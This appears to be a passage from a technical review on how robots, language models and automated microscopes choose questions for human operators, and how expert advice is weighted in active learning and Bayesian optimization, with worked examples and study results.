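If the operator answers "yes" to the first question, the probability of cell 1 rises from 0.40 to 0.64 and the sensor looks there, as it would have done anyway. If the operator answers "no", cell 2 becomes the most likely, at 0.48, and the sensor looks there instead. The "yes" reduces entropy more (by 0.35 bits, against 0.20 for the "no"), but only the "no" changes where the sensor looks.

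The value of information counts only such changes. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, define the expected gain from a query $q$ as:

$$\mathrm{Gain}(q) = \sum_o P(o \mid q)\,\big[V(\pi_o \mid o) - V(\pi_0 \mid o)\big]$$

Here $o$ is a possible answer, $\pi_0$ is the best plan before asking, and $\pi_o$ is the best plan after hearing $o$. $V(\pi \mid o)$ is the expected reward of plan $\pi$ given answer $o$. The formula evaluates both plans using the updated belief, so an answer that lowers the expected reward does not count as a loss. The system picks the query with the largest gain after subtracting the penalty for asking it, and asks nothing if no query's gain exceeds its penalty.

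Suppose a rescue team can go to only one of the four cells. Without an answer, it goes to cell 1 and has a 40% chance of finding the hiker. If the answer to "Is it in cell 1 or 4?" is "yes", the team still goes to cell 1. If the answer is "no", the team goes to cell 2, where the chance is 48%, compared with 16% in cell 1. Switching cells therefore adds 32 percentage points half the time, so asking the question raises the overall chance of finding the hiker by 16 points.

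| Question | Information gain (bits) | Chance of going to the right cell | Value (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in cell 1 or 4? | 0.28 | 56% | 16 |
| Is it in cell 1? | 0.27 | 56% | 16 |
| Is it in cell 2? | 0.24 | 56% | 16 |
| Is it in cell 3 or 4? | 0.24 | 48% | 8 |
| Is it in cell 4? | 0.10 | 40% | 0 |

The third and fourth questions give the same amount of information, but the third is worth twice as much to the team. The last question gives some information but is worth nothing, because even a "yes" would only raise cell 4 to 31%, the same as cell 1.

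Cohn and colleagues tested their rule on two small simulated problems. In one, a robot crossed a grid of nine squares without knowing how reliably its movements worked, and could ask the operator about one of them. The rule's question improved the robot's reward by 0.715 on average, compared with 0.382 for a random question. The best single question, chosen with hindsight, gained 0.740. The simulated operator always gave the correct answer.

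The rule is optimal if the system can ask only one question and then never changes its plan again, but like other myopic rules it can undervalue questions whose answers are more useful together than separately. For example, the system might ask two independent observers, each right 80% of the time, "Is it in cell 4?" Two "yes" answers would make cell 4 the best destination, so asking both observers would be worth about 5 points, although asking either one alone would be worth nothing.

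### The cost of asking and waiting

The simplest way to account for the burden of asking is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each question. Doshi-Velez et al. (2012) describe a dialogue system that might receive a small penalty for taking up the user's time with each question and a large reward for completing the task. The ratio of the two determines how many questions it asks. HARPS, the drone search system that learns from sketches, also applies a small penalty. *When a Robot Reaches Out for Human Help* considers robots that would get stuck without help. If the penalty for asking is large enough, the optimal plan is also the one least likely to need help.

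A fixed penalty is easy to compute but doesn't account for how busy the operator is. The same question burdens the operator more when they are already close to the 70% utilization at which performance may start to drop, so a better penalty would rise with the operator's workload.

Answers also take time to arrive. The operator may have to finish another task, work out what the robot is asking and think about the reply. In *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh therefore choose the question together with what the robot does while it waits. The score for each combination is the reward the robot expects to collect before the answer arrives, plus the value of the best plan from wherever the robot will then be, minus a penalty for asking the question.

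A drone that has asked "Is it in cell 1 or 4?" could fly straight to cell 1, but would have to double back after a "no". If the answer is expected soon, a position between cells 1 and 2 might be better. If it could take ten minutes, the drone should probably search cell 1 in the meantime. The method allows only one unanswered question at a time and assumes the operator answers truthfully.

### From oracles to people in offices

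Early models of robots that ask for help left out human error. In *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007) introduced the OPOMDP, in which the robot gets no observations from its surroundings. At each step it either acts or consults an oracle, which may be a person or a very accurate sensor. The oracle reports the exact state of the world, and each query reduces the robot's reward by a fixed amount. In the rescue example, an oracle would raise the team's chance from 40% to 100%, so its answer would be worth up to 60 points.

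Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, replaced the oracle with office workers who may be out or mistaken. A robot that is unsure where it is can ask the person in the nearest office. That person can say where the robot is but does not tell it where to go. The model is called a HOP-POMDP, for "human observation provider", and gives the person at each location $s$ an availability $\alpha_s$, an accuracy $\eta_s$ and a cost of asking $\lambda_s$:

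$$P(\text{no answer}) = 1 - \alpha_s \qquad P(\text{correct}) = \alpha_s \eta_s \qquad P(\text{wrong}) = \alpha_s (1 - \eta_s)$$

If a person answers 60% of questions and gets 80% of those right, then 48% of all questions get a correct answer, 12% get a wrong one and 40% get none.

The robot can learn from silence in this model. If it is equally likely to be outside an office whose occupant answers 90% of the time or one whose occupant answers 20% of the time, and nobody answers, there is an 89% chance it is outside the second office. Asking the same person again does not help, because Rosenthal and colleagues assume a repeated question would get the same response. The robot must then take the best action that does not involve asking.

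The robot incurs the penalty $\lambda_s$ only if the person answers, on the assumption that an unanswered request bothers nobody. Asking people who are rarely available therefore carries little expected penalty. The assumption suits an empty office better than a control room, where an operator may read a question, lose track of another task and still not reply.

The robot can learn people's availability and accuracy as it works by sometimes trying random actions and otherwise following its current best plan. In a five-state simulation, it estimated that two people were available 67% and 41% of the time, when the true figures were 70% and 40%. It recalculated its plan 20 to 30 times, whereas earlier methods needed thousands of recalculations or more on a problem of similar size. But it took 1,000 to 2,000 runs to get close to the true values, far more than most sensing missions would allow.

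The robot also earned less while it was learning, with an average reward of 3.0 against 5.6 for a robot that knew the true figures from the start. A version that never experimented averaged 4.7, but Rosenthal and colleagues still preferred their method because that version did very badly whenever it started with the less available person.

Rosenthal and colleagues then planned a route through a model of their own building, using availability data from a study of 78 offices. The planner chose a longer route over the shortest one because it passed more people likely to be in their offices. They conclude that this would increase the number of successful trips, though they do not report success rates for the two routes.

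### Exploring over a slow link

An underwater robot may be unable to send most of the data it needs to ask about. Radio barely travels through seawater, so vehicles without a cable communicate by sound. *Streaming Scene Maps for Co-Robotic Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Girdhar, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reports a peak rate of about 10 kilobits per second over a kilometer. At that rate, a one-megabyte photograph would take more than 13 minutes to send.

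Their robot sends a map instead. Like Aqua, the swimming robot that followed a diver, it learns its own visual categories, and each pixel of the map shows the category of one patch of seabed. The scientist can request a sample image to see what a category represents. The map can distinguish individual coral species or group them as one kind of reef, depending on the bandwidth and the scientist's needs.

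The scientist still has to tell the robot which categories matter. *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, by Jamieson, How and Girdhar, deals with a scientist who can judge a picture on sight but cannot write down in advance what makes one interesting. The robot works as follows:

1. It photographs the seabed and reduces each image to a short list of proportions $z$, such as 70% sand and 30% coral.
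2. A simple statistical model, $g(z)$, estimates the probability that the scientist would find the image interesting. The robot retrains it whenever a new label arrives.
3. The planner predicts what the robot would see along each of several paths, adds up the predicted interest and follows the best path.
4. Whenever the link is free, the robot sends one unlabeled image, and the scientist replies "interesting" or "not interesting".

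Jamieson and colleagues consider three ways to choose that image. The first picks the image whose label is most uncertain:

$$h_{\text{entropy}}(z) = H[g(z)]$$

A very uncertain label may still teach the model little. The second criterion therefore picks the image whose label should most reduce uncertainty about similar images:

$$h_{\text{info}}(z) = H[g(z)] - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H[g_y(z)]\big]$$

Here $y$ is the scientist's possible reply and $g_y$ is the model after retraining with that reply. The third criterion, which is new in their paper, is regret:

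$$h_{\text{regret}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[R_y(\tau_y) - R_y(\tau_0)\big]$$

$\tau_0$ is the path the robot would follow now, $\tau_y$ is the path it would choose after the reply, and $R_y$ is the predicted number of interesting images along a path after retraining. The expression has the same form as the gain that Cohn and colleagues calculate, with paths instead of plans. Both are zero if no possible answer would change what the robot does.

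Suppose the robot plans to follow a path over coral that should yield 3 interesting images. A second path over sponges should yield 2, but nobody has labeled a sponge yet, and there is a 50% chance that the scientist is interested in sponges. A "yes" would raise the second path's prediction to 4, so the robot would switch and gain 1 image. A "no" would not change the robot's path, so the sponge photograph has an expected regret of 0.5. The scientist's interest in starfish could be just as uncertain, but a starfish photograph has an expected regret of zero if neither path leads to more starfish.

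### What the regret criterion achieved

The first experiment used 30 artificial maps of 100 by 100 pixels, divided into patches of different visual categories. The second used an expert-annotated map of a real Hawaiian reef, with 30 sets of simulated interests. The simulated scientist gave each category a probability of being interesting, and a random draw decided whether each location was interesting.

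Each mission lasted 300 steps, and the robot started with no labels. At every step it compared 50 random paths and followed the best one. Jamieson and colleagues varied the bandwidth by changing how many steps a label took to arrive. They tested regret and information gain against two baselines, which sent images at random or at regular intervals. They did not include the pure entropy criterion. They ran 36 missions for each combination of map, bandwidth and criterion, or 69,120 in total.

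Regret matched or beat the other criteria at every bandwidth in both experiments. Its largest advantage came at intermediate bandwidths, where the robot collected 17% more reward than with the next-best criterion. With a fast link the robot could get a label for almost every image, so the order hardly mattered, and with a very slow one it learned little before the mission ended, whichever images it sent.

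Information gain produced more accurate maps of the scientist's interests, but regret yielded more interesting images. A team that wants to train a model for future missions might therefore prefer information gain, while regret is the better choice for a team with only one dive. Letting the robot plan its path as it went mattered much more than the choice of criterion. Robots that did this beat fixed back-and-forth routes by up to 29.7% when the link was very slow and by up to 230% when it was fast.

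The simulations were favorable in several ways. The robot's observations contained no noise, and it described each image using the same categories that determined the simulated scientist's interests. Every label was correct, and bandwidth was the only limit on asking. A real scientist would also have limited patience for reviewing hundreds of pictures of sand.

### People as labelers

Operators answer some questions more reliably than others. In the four-cell search, "Is it in cell 1 or 4?" gains the most information if the operator is right 80% of the time on every question. But if cells 1 and 4 are far apart on the map and the operator has to check both, accuracy on that question may be lower. Below about 78%, "Is it in cell 3 or 4?" becomes more informative, provided the operator still answers it with 80% accuracy. At 70%, the first question gains only 0.12 bits, less than half of what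 it gains at 80%. Fatigue can also lower accuracy over a long session.

Letting operators answer "I don't know" can make their answers much more informative. An operator who knows the answer 60% of the time and otherwise guesses will be right 80% of the time, so a forced answer to the first question gains 0.28 bits. If the same operator says "I don't know" instead of guessing, the question gains 0.60 bits, because every "yes" and "no" is then correct. This assumes that operators recognize when they are guessing, which people often do imperfectly.

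Systems sometimes send questions in batches to avoid repeated interruptions, but scoring each question separately can fill a batch with duplicates. In the four-cell search, "Is it in cell 2 or 3?" has the same score of 0.28 bits as "Is it in cell 1 or 4?", because a yes to one is a no to the other. A system that picked the two highest scores would ask the same thing twice. It should score the second question by how much information it would add to the first answer.

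The form of a question affects how people experience it. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons compared four forms with 144 people. People had to demonstrate the answer, approve or reject a suggestion, choose the better of two suggestions, or mark which part of a suggestion was good. Half of them worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captioning photographs.

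People found marking the good part the most demanding and frustrating in both tasks, and it took them the longest. Approving or rejecting was among the easiest, and demonstrating the answer was also easy, even though it allowed the most possible responses. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people do not consider all of them. Someone captioning a photograph, for example, does not go through every word they know.

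The participants also pressed a key whenever a circle turned pink, since slow reactions to a second task usually indicate a high mental load. In the captioning task, they reacted fastest while marking the good part, which they had rated the hardest form of question. Koppol and colleagues think people may have had more chances to notice the circle because they took longer to answer. A designer who relied on only one of these measures could choose the wrong form of question. The study did not compare the accuracy of the answers, and it asked only five questions of each form, too few to show much about fatigue.

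A system can also ask about features instead of individual examples. The reef robot might ask, "Does it matter whether the coral is alive?", and the answer could settle the labels of many images at once. In a study reported in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012), 12 people learned unfamiliar tasks from videos, and 82% of their questions were about features. Another 14% asked whether a particular attempt was right, and 4% asked for another demonstration.

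In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt and pour a drink. The robot asked two prepared questions about each task, both of the same kind.

| Type of question | Time for the robot to ask | Time for the person to answer | People who called it the smartest | People who called it the easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label ("Can I pour cereal like this?") | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 | 10 |
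| Demonstration ("Can you show me how to add salt from here?") | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 | 3 |
| Feature ("Can I pour at different heights?") | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 | 5 |

Label and feature questions took about the same time overall, because the robot had to act out a whole movement before it could ask for a label. The difference in ease was not statistically significant. Feature questions caused more confusion, and the experimenter had to repeat at least one of them for five of the 18 people. Without those cases, the average answer took 4.1 seconds. Each type of question went with a different task, so the tasks may explain some of the differences.

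Of the 18 participants, 17 answered label questions with a plain "yes" or "no" and 15 answered feature questions that way, but such answers can mislead. One participant said "yes" to a label question about pouring cereal, then later explained that this was true only for a full box. Another said the feature question about heights had no yes-or-no answer because "it depended". Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots learn to interpret answers such as "sometimes".

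They also report from earlier work that people dislike a constant stream of questions and sometimes ignore those they consider bad. A poor question can therefore reduce the chance that a person answers the next one. The HOP-POMDP does not model this effect because it treats availability as fixed. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) tested several questioning strategies with 26 people and a small humanoid robot. They found that a hybrid strategy was a good compromise between the robot's learning performance and the teacher's workload.

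### Clarifying questions from language models

A planner for the four-cell search can list every yes-or-no question. In ordinary conversation the number of possible questions is unlimited, and so is the number of things that the user might mean. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use a language model to generate both:

1. The model proposes a varied set of hypotheses, such as the people that a player of 20 Questions might have in mind.
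2. It checks each hypothesis against all the earlier answers and discards any that conflict with them.
3. It proposes several questions and predicts how each remaining hypothesis would answer them.
4. The program calculates the expected information gain of each question and asks the best one.

In their example, the program already knows that the person is a man born in the 20th century. Asking "Is this person European?" gains 0.80 bits, because the question splits the remaining candidates almost evenly and the answer is clear for most of them. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as hard to predict, but asking gains only 0.01 bits, because even someone who knew the person's identity would have to guess.

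Choosing questions this way raised the success rate at 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the model to ask. The rate didn't fall in any setup, and it at least doubled in more than half of them.

The method depends on the second step because language models are poor at tracking their own uncertainty. Choudhury and colleagues found that the models typically gave far too much probability to a few hypotheses. Even GPT-4o often proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, and this got worse as the conversation went on.

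Overconfidence is especially harmful to a system that decides whether to ask. If the system in the four-cell search wrongly put the probability of cell 1 at 0.97, no yes-or-no question to the operator would appear to gain more than about 0.03 bits. The system would probably ask nothing, although it would badly need an answer.

Choudhury and colleagues guard against this by treating all the remaining hypotheses as equally likely, but this also ignores real differences in how likely they are. With equal probabilities for the four cells, "Is it in cell 1 or 4?" and "Is it in cell 3 or 4?" would appear equally informative.

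Games with precise rules avoid some of these problems. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), a language model plays a version of Battleship in which it can either fire at a square or ask a question about the hidden ships. The program translates each question into code and runs it on a sample of possible boards, so it can calculate the expected information gain without relying on the model's probability estimates. This method raised the average information gain by up to 0.227 bits per question, to 94.2% of the theoretical maximum. It also eliminated nearly all the questions whose answers could not give the player new information, which had made up 14.6% of GPT-4o's questions and 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's.

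A language model can also learn from examples to ask better questions. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, built a conventional Bayesian program that chose questions by expected information gain, then trained a small, 8-billion-parameter language model to imitate it. The model also learned to write down its current belief before each question.

| Task | Before training | After training | Bayesian program |
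|---|---|---|---|
| Working out three hidden logic circuits (success rate) | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| Recommending a film (0 is the user's favorite, 1 the least liked) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Guessing a secret word (average attempts) | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Models that learned from this program did better than models that learned from a program asking random questions, and clearly better than those that learned from a 70-billion-parameter language model. The skill did not carry over to a type of task missing from the training, so a model trained on films and circuits would probably need new examples before it could help with a drone search.

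In the film task, the Bayesian program assumed that users answer somewhat randomly, so it sometimes repeated a question to check the answer. The simulated users always answered the same way, so the repetition wasted a turn. It might also annoy a real operator. The program also chose each question for its immediate information gain, without considering the final decision. In the four-cell search, it would not favor "Is it in cell 2?" over "Is it in cell 3 or 4?", though the first is worth twice as much to the rescue team.

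## Scientists in the active-learning loop of automated instruments

An automated microscope gets its labels from its own measurements, so the scientist can steer the learning instead of answering questions. Steering matters because detailed measurements take time and can damage the sample. One image of a material may show thousands of places to examine, but each spectrum records how just one of them responds to a voltage or an electron beam. *Novelty-Driven Target-Space Discovery in Automated Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy* (Pratiush, Barakati and colleagues, 2026) describes a microscope that takes the image first and then decides, one point at a time, where to take a spectrum.

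### One cycle of an automated microscope

1. The microscope takes a survey image. Software cuts it into small patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, each centered on a point that the microscope could examine in detail.
2. The microscope takes spectra at a few random points.
3. A formula called a scalarizer turns each spectrum into one number, the target property.
4. A model learns to predict that number from the image patch, along with the uncertainty of the prediction.
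5. An acquisition function scores every unmeasured point, and the microscope takes a spectrum at the one with the highest score.
6. The new result joins the data, and the cycle repeats from step 4 until the time runs out.

One example is lead titanate, a material whose electric polarization reverses under a voltage. The spectrum is a loop that shows the response as the voltage rises and falls, and the scalarizer is the loop's area. Mapping the sample on a full 80 × 80 grid could take 6,400 loops.

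The model in step 4 is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs give similar results. A function called the kernel, $k$, gives the similarity of any two patches. After measurements $\mathbf{y}$ at points $X$, the prediction for a new patch $x$ and its variance are:

$$\mu(x) = k(x,X)\,[K + \sigma_n^2 I]^{-1}\,\mathbf{y} \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,[K + \sigma_n^2 I]^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

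$K$ contains the similarities among the measured points, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. If the response is assumed to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before any measurement, then after a single noiseless measurement the predicted mean and variance reduce to $\mu = ky$ and $\sigma^2 = 1 - k^2$.

Suppose the microscope has measured one point and found a response of 2. Candidate A has a similarity of 0.9 to that point, so the model predicts 1.8 with an uncertainty of 0.44. Candidate B has a similarity of only 0.2, so the model predicts 0.4 with an uncertainty of 0.98. A common acquisition function adds the two numbers, with a weight $\beta$ on uncertainty:

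$$a(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

With $\beta = 1$, A scores 2.24 and B scores 1.38, so the microscope exploits existing data by measuring A. With $\beta = 3$, A scores 3.11 and B scores 3.34, so it explores by measuring B.

Deep kernel learning passes each patch through a neural network, $\phi$, that compresses it to a few numbers, and the kernel compares $\phi(x)$ with $\phi(x')$. Comparing the patches pixel by pixel works poorly, because the same defect shifted by a few pixels would look like a different structure. Training adjusts the network and the Gaussian process together, so that patches with similar responses end up close to each other. Early in a run there are few spectra to learn from, so the learned similarities may be inaccurate, which would make the uncertainties wrong as well.

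### Searching for novelty

A scientist who doesn't know what a sample contains may want to see every kind of response, not just the strongest. Pratiush and colleagues adapt an algorithm called BEACON for this purpose. It draws a random value $\hat{y}(x)$ from the model's prediction for each candidate and measures its average distance from the $k$ closest responses in an "elite set":

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} |\hat{y}(x) - y_j|$$

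The elite set is the top fraction of the measurements so far, ranked by a user-defined criterion. Suppose it contains responses of 11, 12, 18 and 19, and $k = 2$. A candidate with a draw of 18.5 scores 0.5 and one with a draw of 15 scores 3, so the microscope measures the second, although the first has the higher draw.

A candidate with no response would score 11.5. If the criterion favors strong responses, spots with no response never enter the elite set, so they still count as novel no matter how many the microscope measures. The scientist therefore still has to decide what counts as interesting, even though the algorithm has no fixed target value. Pratiush and colleagues say only that the method partly removes the need to define a reward in advance. They compared it with standard acquisition functions on existing datasets before running it on a live electron microscope.

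### What a scientist can change during a run

According to Pratiush and colleagues, an operator can prioritize particular objects in the image, refine the scalarizer and adjust the balance between exploration and exploitation. Scientists can also rule out regions, discard measurements, pick points by hand or replace the model.

| Change | What the scientist needs to see | When to decide | Effect on later learning |
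|---|---|---|---|
| Target property | Example spectra, with the number that each one gets | Before the next model update | Software can rescore old spectra, but their locations suit the old target |
| Exploration and exploitation | Maps of predictions and uncertainties | At any time | Old data remain valid; new points spread out or bunch together |
| Excluded region | The survey image and the next planned point | Before the microscope gets there | The model gets no data from inside the region |
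| Rejected measurement | The spectrum and how well it fits the expected physics | Before the next model update | An error disappears, but so does the information |
| Hand-picked point | The survey image and the points already measured | Before the next measurement starts | Predictions change for all similar patches |
| Model | Prediction errors and training times | During a pause | Every prediction, uncertainty and score changes |

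Rejecting a measurement can cause the instrument to repeat it. In the two-candidate example, discarding the only measurement would return both predictions to 0 and both uncertainties to 1. The rejected point would then look unexplored, so a microscope that selects points with high uncertainty might go straight back to it. The scientist may have to exclude the region as well.

The choice of target property has the widest influence on what the microscope measures. In *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, Kalinin (2026) maps the same metal nanoparticles using two energy bands of the same spectra, 0.52 to 0.70 and 0.8 to 1.0 electronvolts. The maps differ, so a microscope seeking strong responses in one band would take different measurements from one using the other.

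A scientist has little time to review each measurement point. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) analyzed an archive of about 118,000 images and spectra from an atomic force microscope, which examines a surface with a fine tip. The archive covers 1,828 hours of acquisition, or about 56 seconds per record on average. Half of that acquisition was done before 8:00 or after 18:00. For much of the time, a scientist could only have set rules in advance or made the instrument wait.

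Scientists began intervening in the active-learning loops of automated instruments fairly recently. Pratiush, Houston and colleagues (2025), in *Mic-hackathon 2024*, report that most automated microscopes had followed fixed policies, such as finding a known type of object and measuring it. Active learning remained rare because software control of microscopes was immature, real-time analysis was hard, and few microscopists had experience designing such workflows.

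Human-in-the-loop workflows for electron and scanning probe microscopy let scientists change the target without issuing every command. In *A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system* (Biswas, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the scientist shapes the target spectrum while the microscope collects data. *Scientific Exploration with Expert Knowledge (SEEK) in Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy* (2024) adds task-specific expert guidance. In *Unraveling the Impact of Initial Choices and In-Loop Interventions on Learning Dynamics*, Slautin, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how choices made before a run and interventions during it affect the model.

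### Keeping bad measurements out

A microscope that targets whatever its model predicts badly will also target noise, much as Aqua followed a diver. *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments* (Harris, Vasudevan and Liu, 2024) addressed data quality in Bayesian optimization. *Quality-Controlled Active Learning via Gaussian Processes for Robust Structure—Property Learning* (Chowdhury, Narasimha and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage noise does in active learning and tested a remedy called ActiveQC.

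ActiveQC fits each spectrum with the equation for a vibrating spring, which describes how the microscope's tip should respond. The quality of the fit, $R^2$, is close to 1 for a clean spectrum and much lower for a noisy one. A Gaussian process uses these values to predict the quality $q$ at every unmeasured point, and a threshold $\tau$ then acts as a gate:

$$a(x) = \begin{cases} 0.90\,\hat{e}(x) + 0.05\,d(x) + 0.05\,r(x) & \text{if } q(x) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

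Here $\hat{e}$ is the model's predicted error, $d$ is the distance from the existing data, and $r$ measures how typical the point is of the unmeasured points. A noisy point gets a score of zero, even if it otherwise looks interesting.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on 1,225 existing pairs of image patches and spectra from lead titanate, after adding noise to about 30% of them in one part of the sample. The two tasks were to predict the spectrum from the image and the image from the spectrum. The errors below were measured at the last step, on clean data only, and averaged over 30 trials.

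| Method | Error, image to spectrum | Error, spectrum to image |
|---|---|---|
| Random points | 0.0355 | 0.0256 |
| Active learning without a gate | 0.0394 | 0.0298 |
| ActiveQC, threshold 0.02 | 0.0328 | 0.0249 |
| ActiveQC, threshold 0.22 | 0.0297 | 0.0196 |
| ActiveQC, threshold 0.42 | 0.0292 | 0.0214 |
| ActiveQC, threshold 0.62 | 0.0318 | 0.0259 |
| ActiveQC, threshold 0.82 | 0.0473 | 0.0506 |

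Active learning without a gate did 11% worse than picking points at random on the first task and 16% worse on the second. An overly strict gate did even worse because it discarded most of the useful points. Between those extremes, the method worked across a wide range of thresholds, so a scientist would not need to choose one precisely. The test suited the method because the noise affected one continuous area, which a Gaussian process could easily locate.

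They then ran ActiveQC on a live microscope, where an expert chose the threshold at each stage after looking at the spectra and quality scores. ActiveQC explored three regions of a new sample, and random sampling explored three others. The two methods could not share a region, because each measurement can permanently alter the material. ActiveQC's worst spectra were visibly better than random sampling's. The experiment did not include a run with a fixed threshold, so it does not show whether the expert's adjustments helped.

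This kind of gate can also hide discoveries. A part of the sample that doesn't behave like a spring would fit the equation badly and get the same low score as noise. Someone has to look at a few of the rejected spectra to tell the difference.

### Rewarding the right kind of progress

Most automated microscopes choose only where to take the next spectrum. Kalinin's controller can also choose whether to take an image or a spectrum, set the image size and scan speed, and decide when to correct for drift. An image brings no immediate reward, but it can make a later spectrum more useful, so a rule that considers only the next step would undervalue it.

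In tests on existing electron-microscope data, the models and acquisition functions that worked best for finding the strongest response differed from those that worked best for learning how structure affects response. Choosing a model therefore partly means choosing a scientific goal, and a scientist who changes the goal halfway through may need to change the model too. Deep kernel learning had the lowest error when it could learn from the full dataset, but a random forest offered a good compromise between accuracy and computing time, and simple acquisition functions were hard to outperform.

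Kalinin also reduces the influence of a model that has seen little data. A "maturity" weight multiplies the rewards that depend on the model's own predictions:

$$\omega(N) = \frac{N}{N + N_0}$$

$N$ is the number of spectra so far, and $N_0$ comes from earlier experiments on how fast the model learns. If $N_0$ is 40, the weight is 0.2 after 10 spectra, 0.5 after 40 and 0.8 after 160. A scientist's judgment could make up for the low weight early in a run, but Kalinin did not test this.

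In the tests with drift, correcting the position greatly improved accuracy but left less time for spectra. Kalinin assumed the time costs and simulated the effect of scan speed, so the size of this trade-off will vary between instruments.

### Expert advice in Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization uses the same cycle to find the best setting, such as the best battery recipe, instead of mapping a whole sample. Experts can supply a prior, a function $\pi(x)$ that is high where they expect the best setting to be. They can also respond to the optimizer's suggestions. The simplest response is to accept or reject a single suggestion. In *Human-AI Collaborative Bayesian Optimisation*, the expert changes the recommended point or marks good and bad regions. In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024), the expert picks from several candidates.

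*Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, suggests that experts could intervene at every step, only when the model's uncertainty is high, or only when several candidates have nearly equal scores. In the last case, choosing a different one of these candidates sacrifices little, because it scores almost as well as the optimizer's choice.

*Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026) tested how often to consult an expert, using simulated experts and 20 evaluations per run. With a weak expert, raising the number of consultations from one to 16 reduced the final gap to the best possible result from 3.20 to 2.68. The gap was much smaller with a strong expert, at 0.98 after one consultation and 1.19 after 16, so more consultations did not help.

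### When the expert is wrong

A prior can steer the optimizer away from the best setting. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, limit the damage by letting the prior fade. At step $n$, they multiply the acquisition function by $\pi(x)^{\beta/n}$, where $\beta$ expresses confidence in the expert. Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HapBO*, use a multiplier that never fades but has a floor:

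$$M(x) = (1 - \alpha) + \alpha\,\pi(x)$$

The trust level $\alpha$ cannot exceed 0.9, so the multiplier never falls below 0.1. The expert can describe the prior in ordinary language. A language model translates the description into a fixed vocabulary before the run, and a conventional program turns the translation into $\pi$.

Suppose a mistaken expert gives the best setting a $\pi$ of 0.1 and a worse setting a $\pi$ of 1. The table shows how much of the best setting's score remains when $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.9$.

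| Step | Fading prior | Prior with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000001 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The fading prior almost rules out the best setting at first but hardly affects it by step 100. The floor prevents the extreme early penalty, but its own penalty stays constant for the whole run.

Hvarfner and colleagues prove that their method converges at the usual rate whatever the prior. Giroux and colleagues prove that, for noiseless measurements and a standard acquisition function, a wrong prior worsens the usual bound on the remaining error by at most a factor of 10. In the example, the factor is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. A prior that is right about the best setting does not worsen the bound, even if it is wrong everywhere else.

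Such guarantees may not protect a short experiment. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026), which also fades out the expert's preferences, gives a "no-harm" guarantee that applies asymptotically, meaning in the long run. In an experiment with 20 measurements, a wrong prior could waste most of them without violating any of these guarantees. Good advice is also most valuable in short experiments. Giroux and colleagues report that their priors improved results with only 12 to 20 measurements in two practical applications, one of which was finding where to stimulate a rat's motor cortex.

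Another approach is to test the advice before using it. *DisCoMBO* (2026) detected misleading priors more accurately than an earlier method. It also recovered over time when the experimenters forced it to accept bad ones.

### An algorithm for accepting and rejecting

Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, present an algorithm called COBOL that needs only accept-or-reject answers. It models both the quantity to minimize, $f$, and the expert's opinion, $g$, where a high $g$ means a likely rejection. Each step works as follows:

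1. COBOL finds the point that standard Bayesian optimization would choose. This is the one with the lowest plausible value of $f$, written $\underline{f}$.
2. It finds a second point that also takes the expert's opinion into account, by minimizing $\underline{f}(x) + \lambda\,\underline{g}(x)$. The weight $\lambda$ rises when the expert seems likely to reject the point and falls otherwise.
3. It checks that the second point could plausibly be the best, and that measuring it would still teach the model something. If either check fails, COBOL measures the standard point without asking the expert.
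4. If both checks succeed and COBOL is unsure what the expert would say, it asks. Otherwise it measures the second point.
5. If the expert accepts, COBOL measures the point. If the expert rejects it, COBOL updates its model of the expert and looks for another.

The second check in step 3 compares the uncertainties at the two points. With the recommended setting, the standard point may be at most three times as uncertain as the expert's. If the uncertainty is 0.6 at the standard point and 0.1 at the expert's, COBOL ignores the expert, because its prediction at the expert's point is already fairly precise. If the values are 0.6 and 0.25, the expert's point passes the check. This prevents a confident but mistaken expert from keeping the search in one familiar area.

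Xu and colleagues prove that even a hostile expert cannot slow COBOL's convergence rate, though the bound is 1.25 times as large as without advice. They also prove that the frequency of questions falls toward zero, because the algorithm learns to predict the expert's answers. The proof assumes that the expert's opinion stays the same, but a scientist's view may well change as results come in. In the user study, experts advised on the design of lithium-ion batteries. COBOL outperformed earlier methods and handled experts whose answers varied in accuracy.

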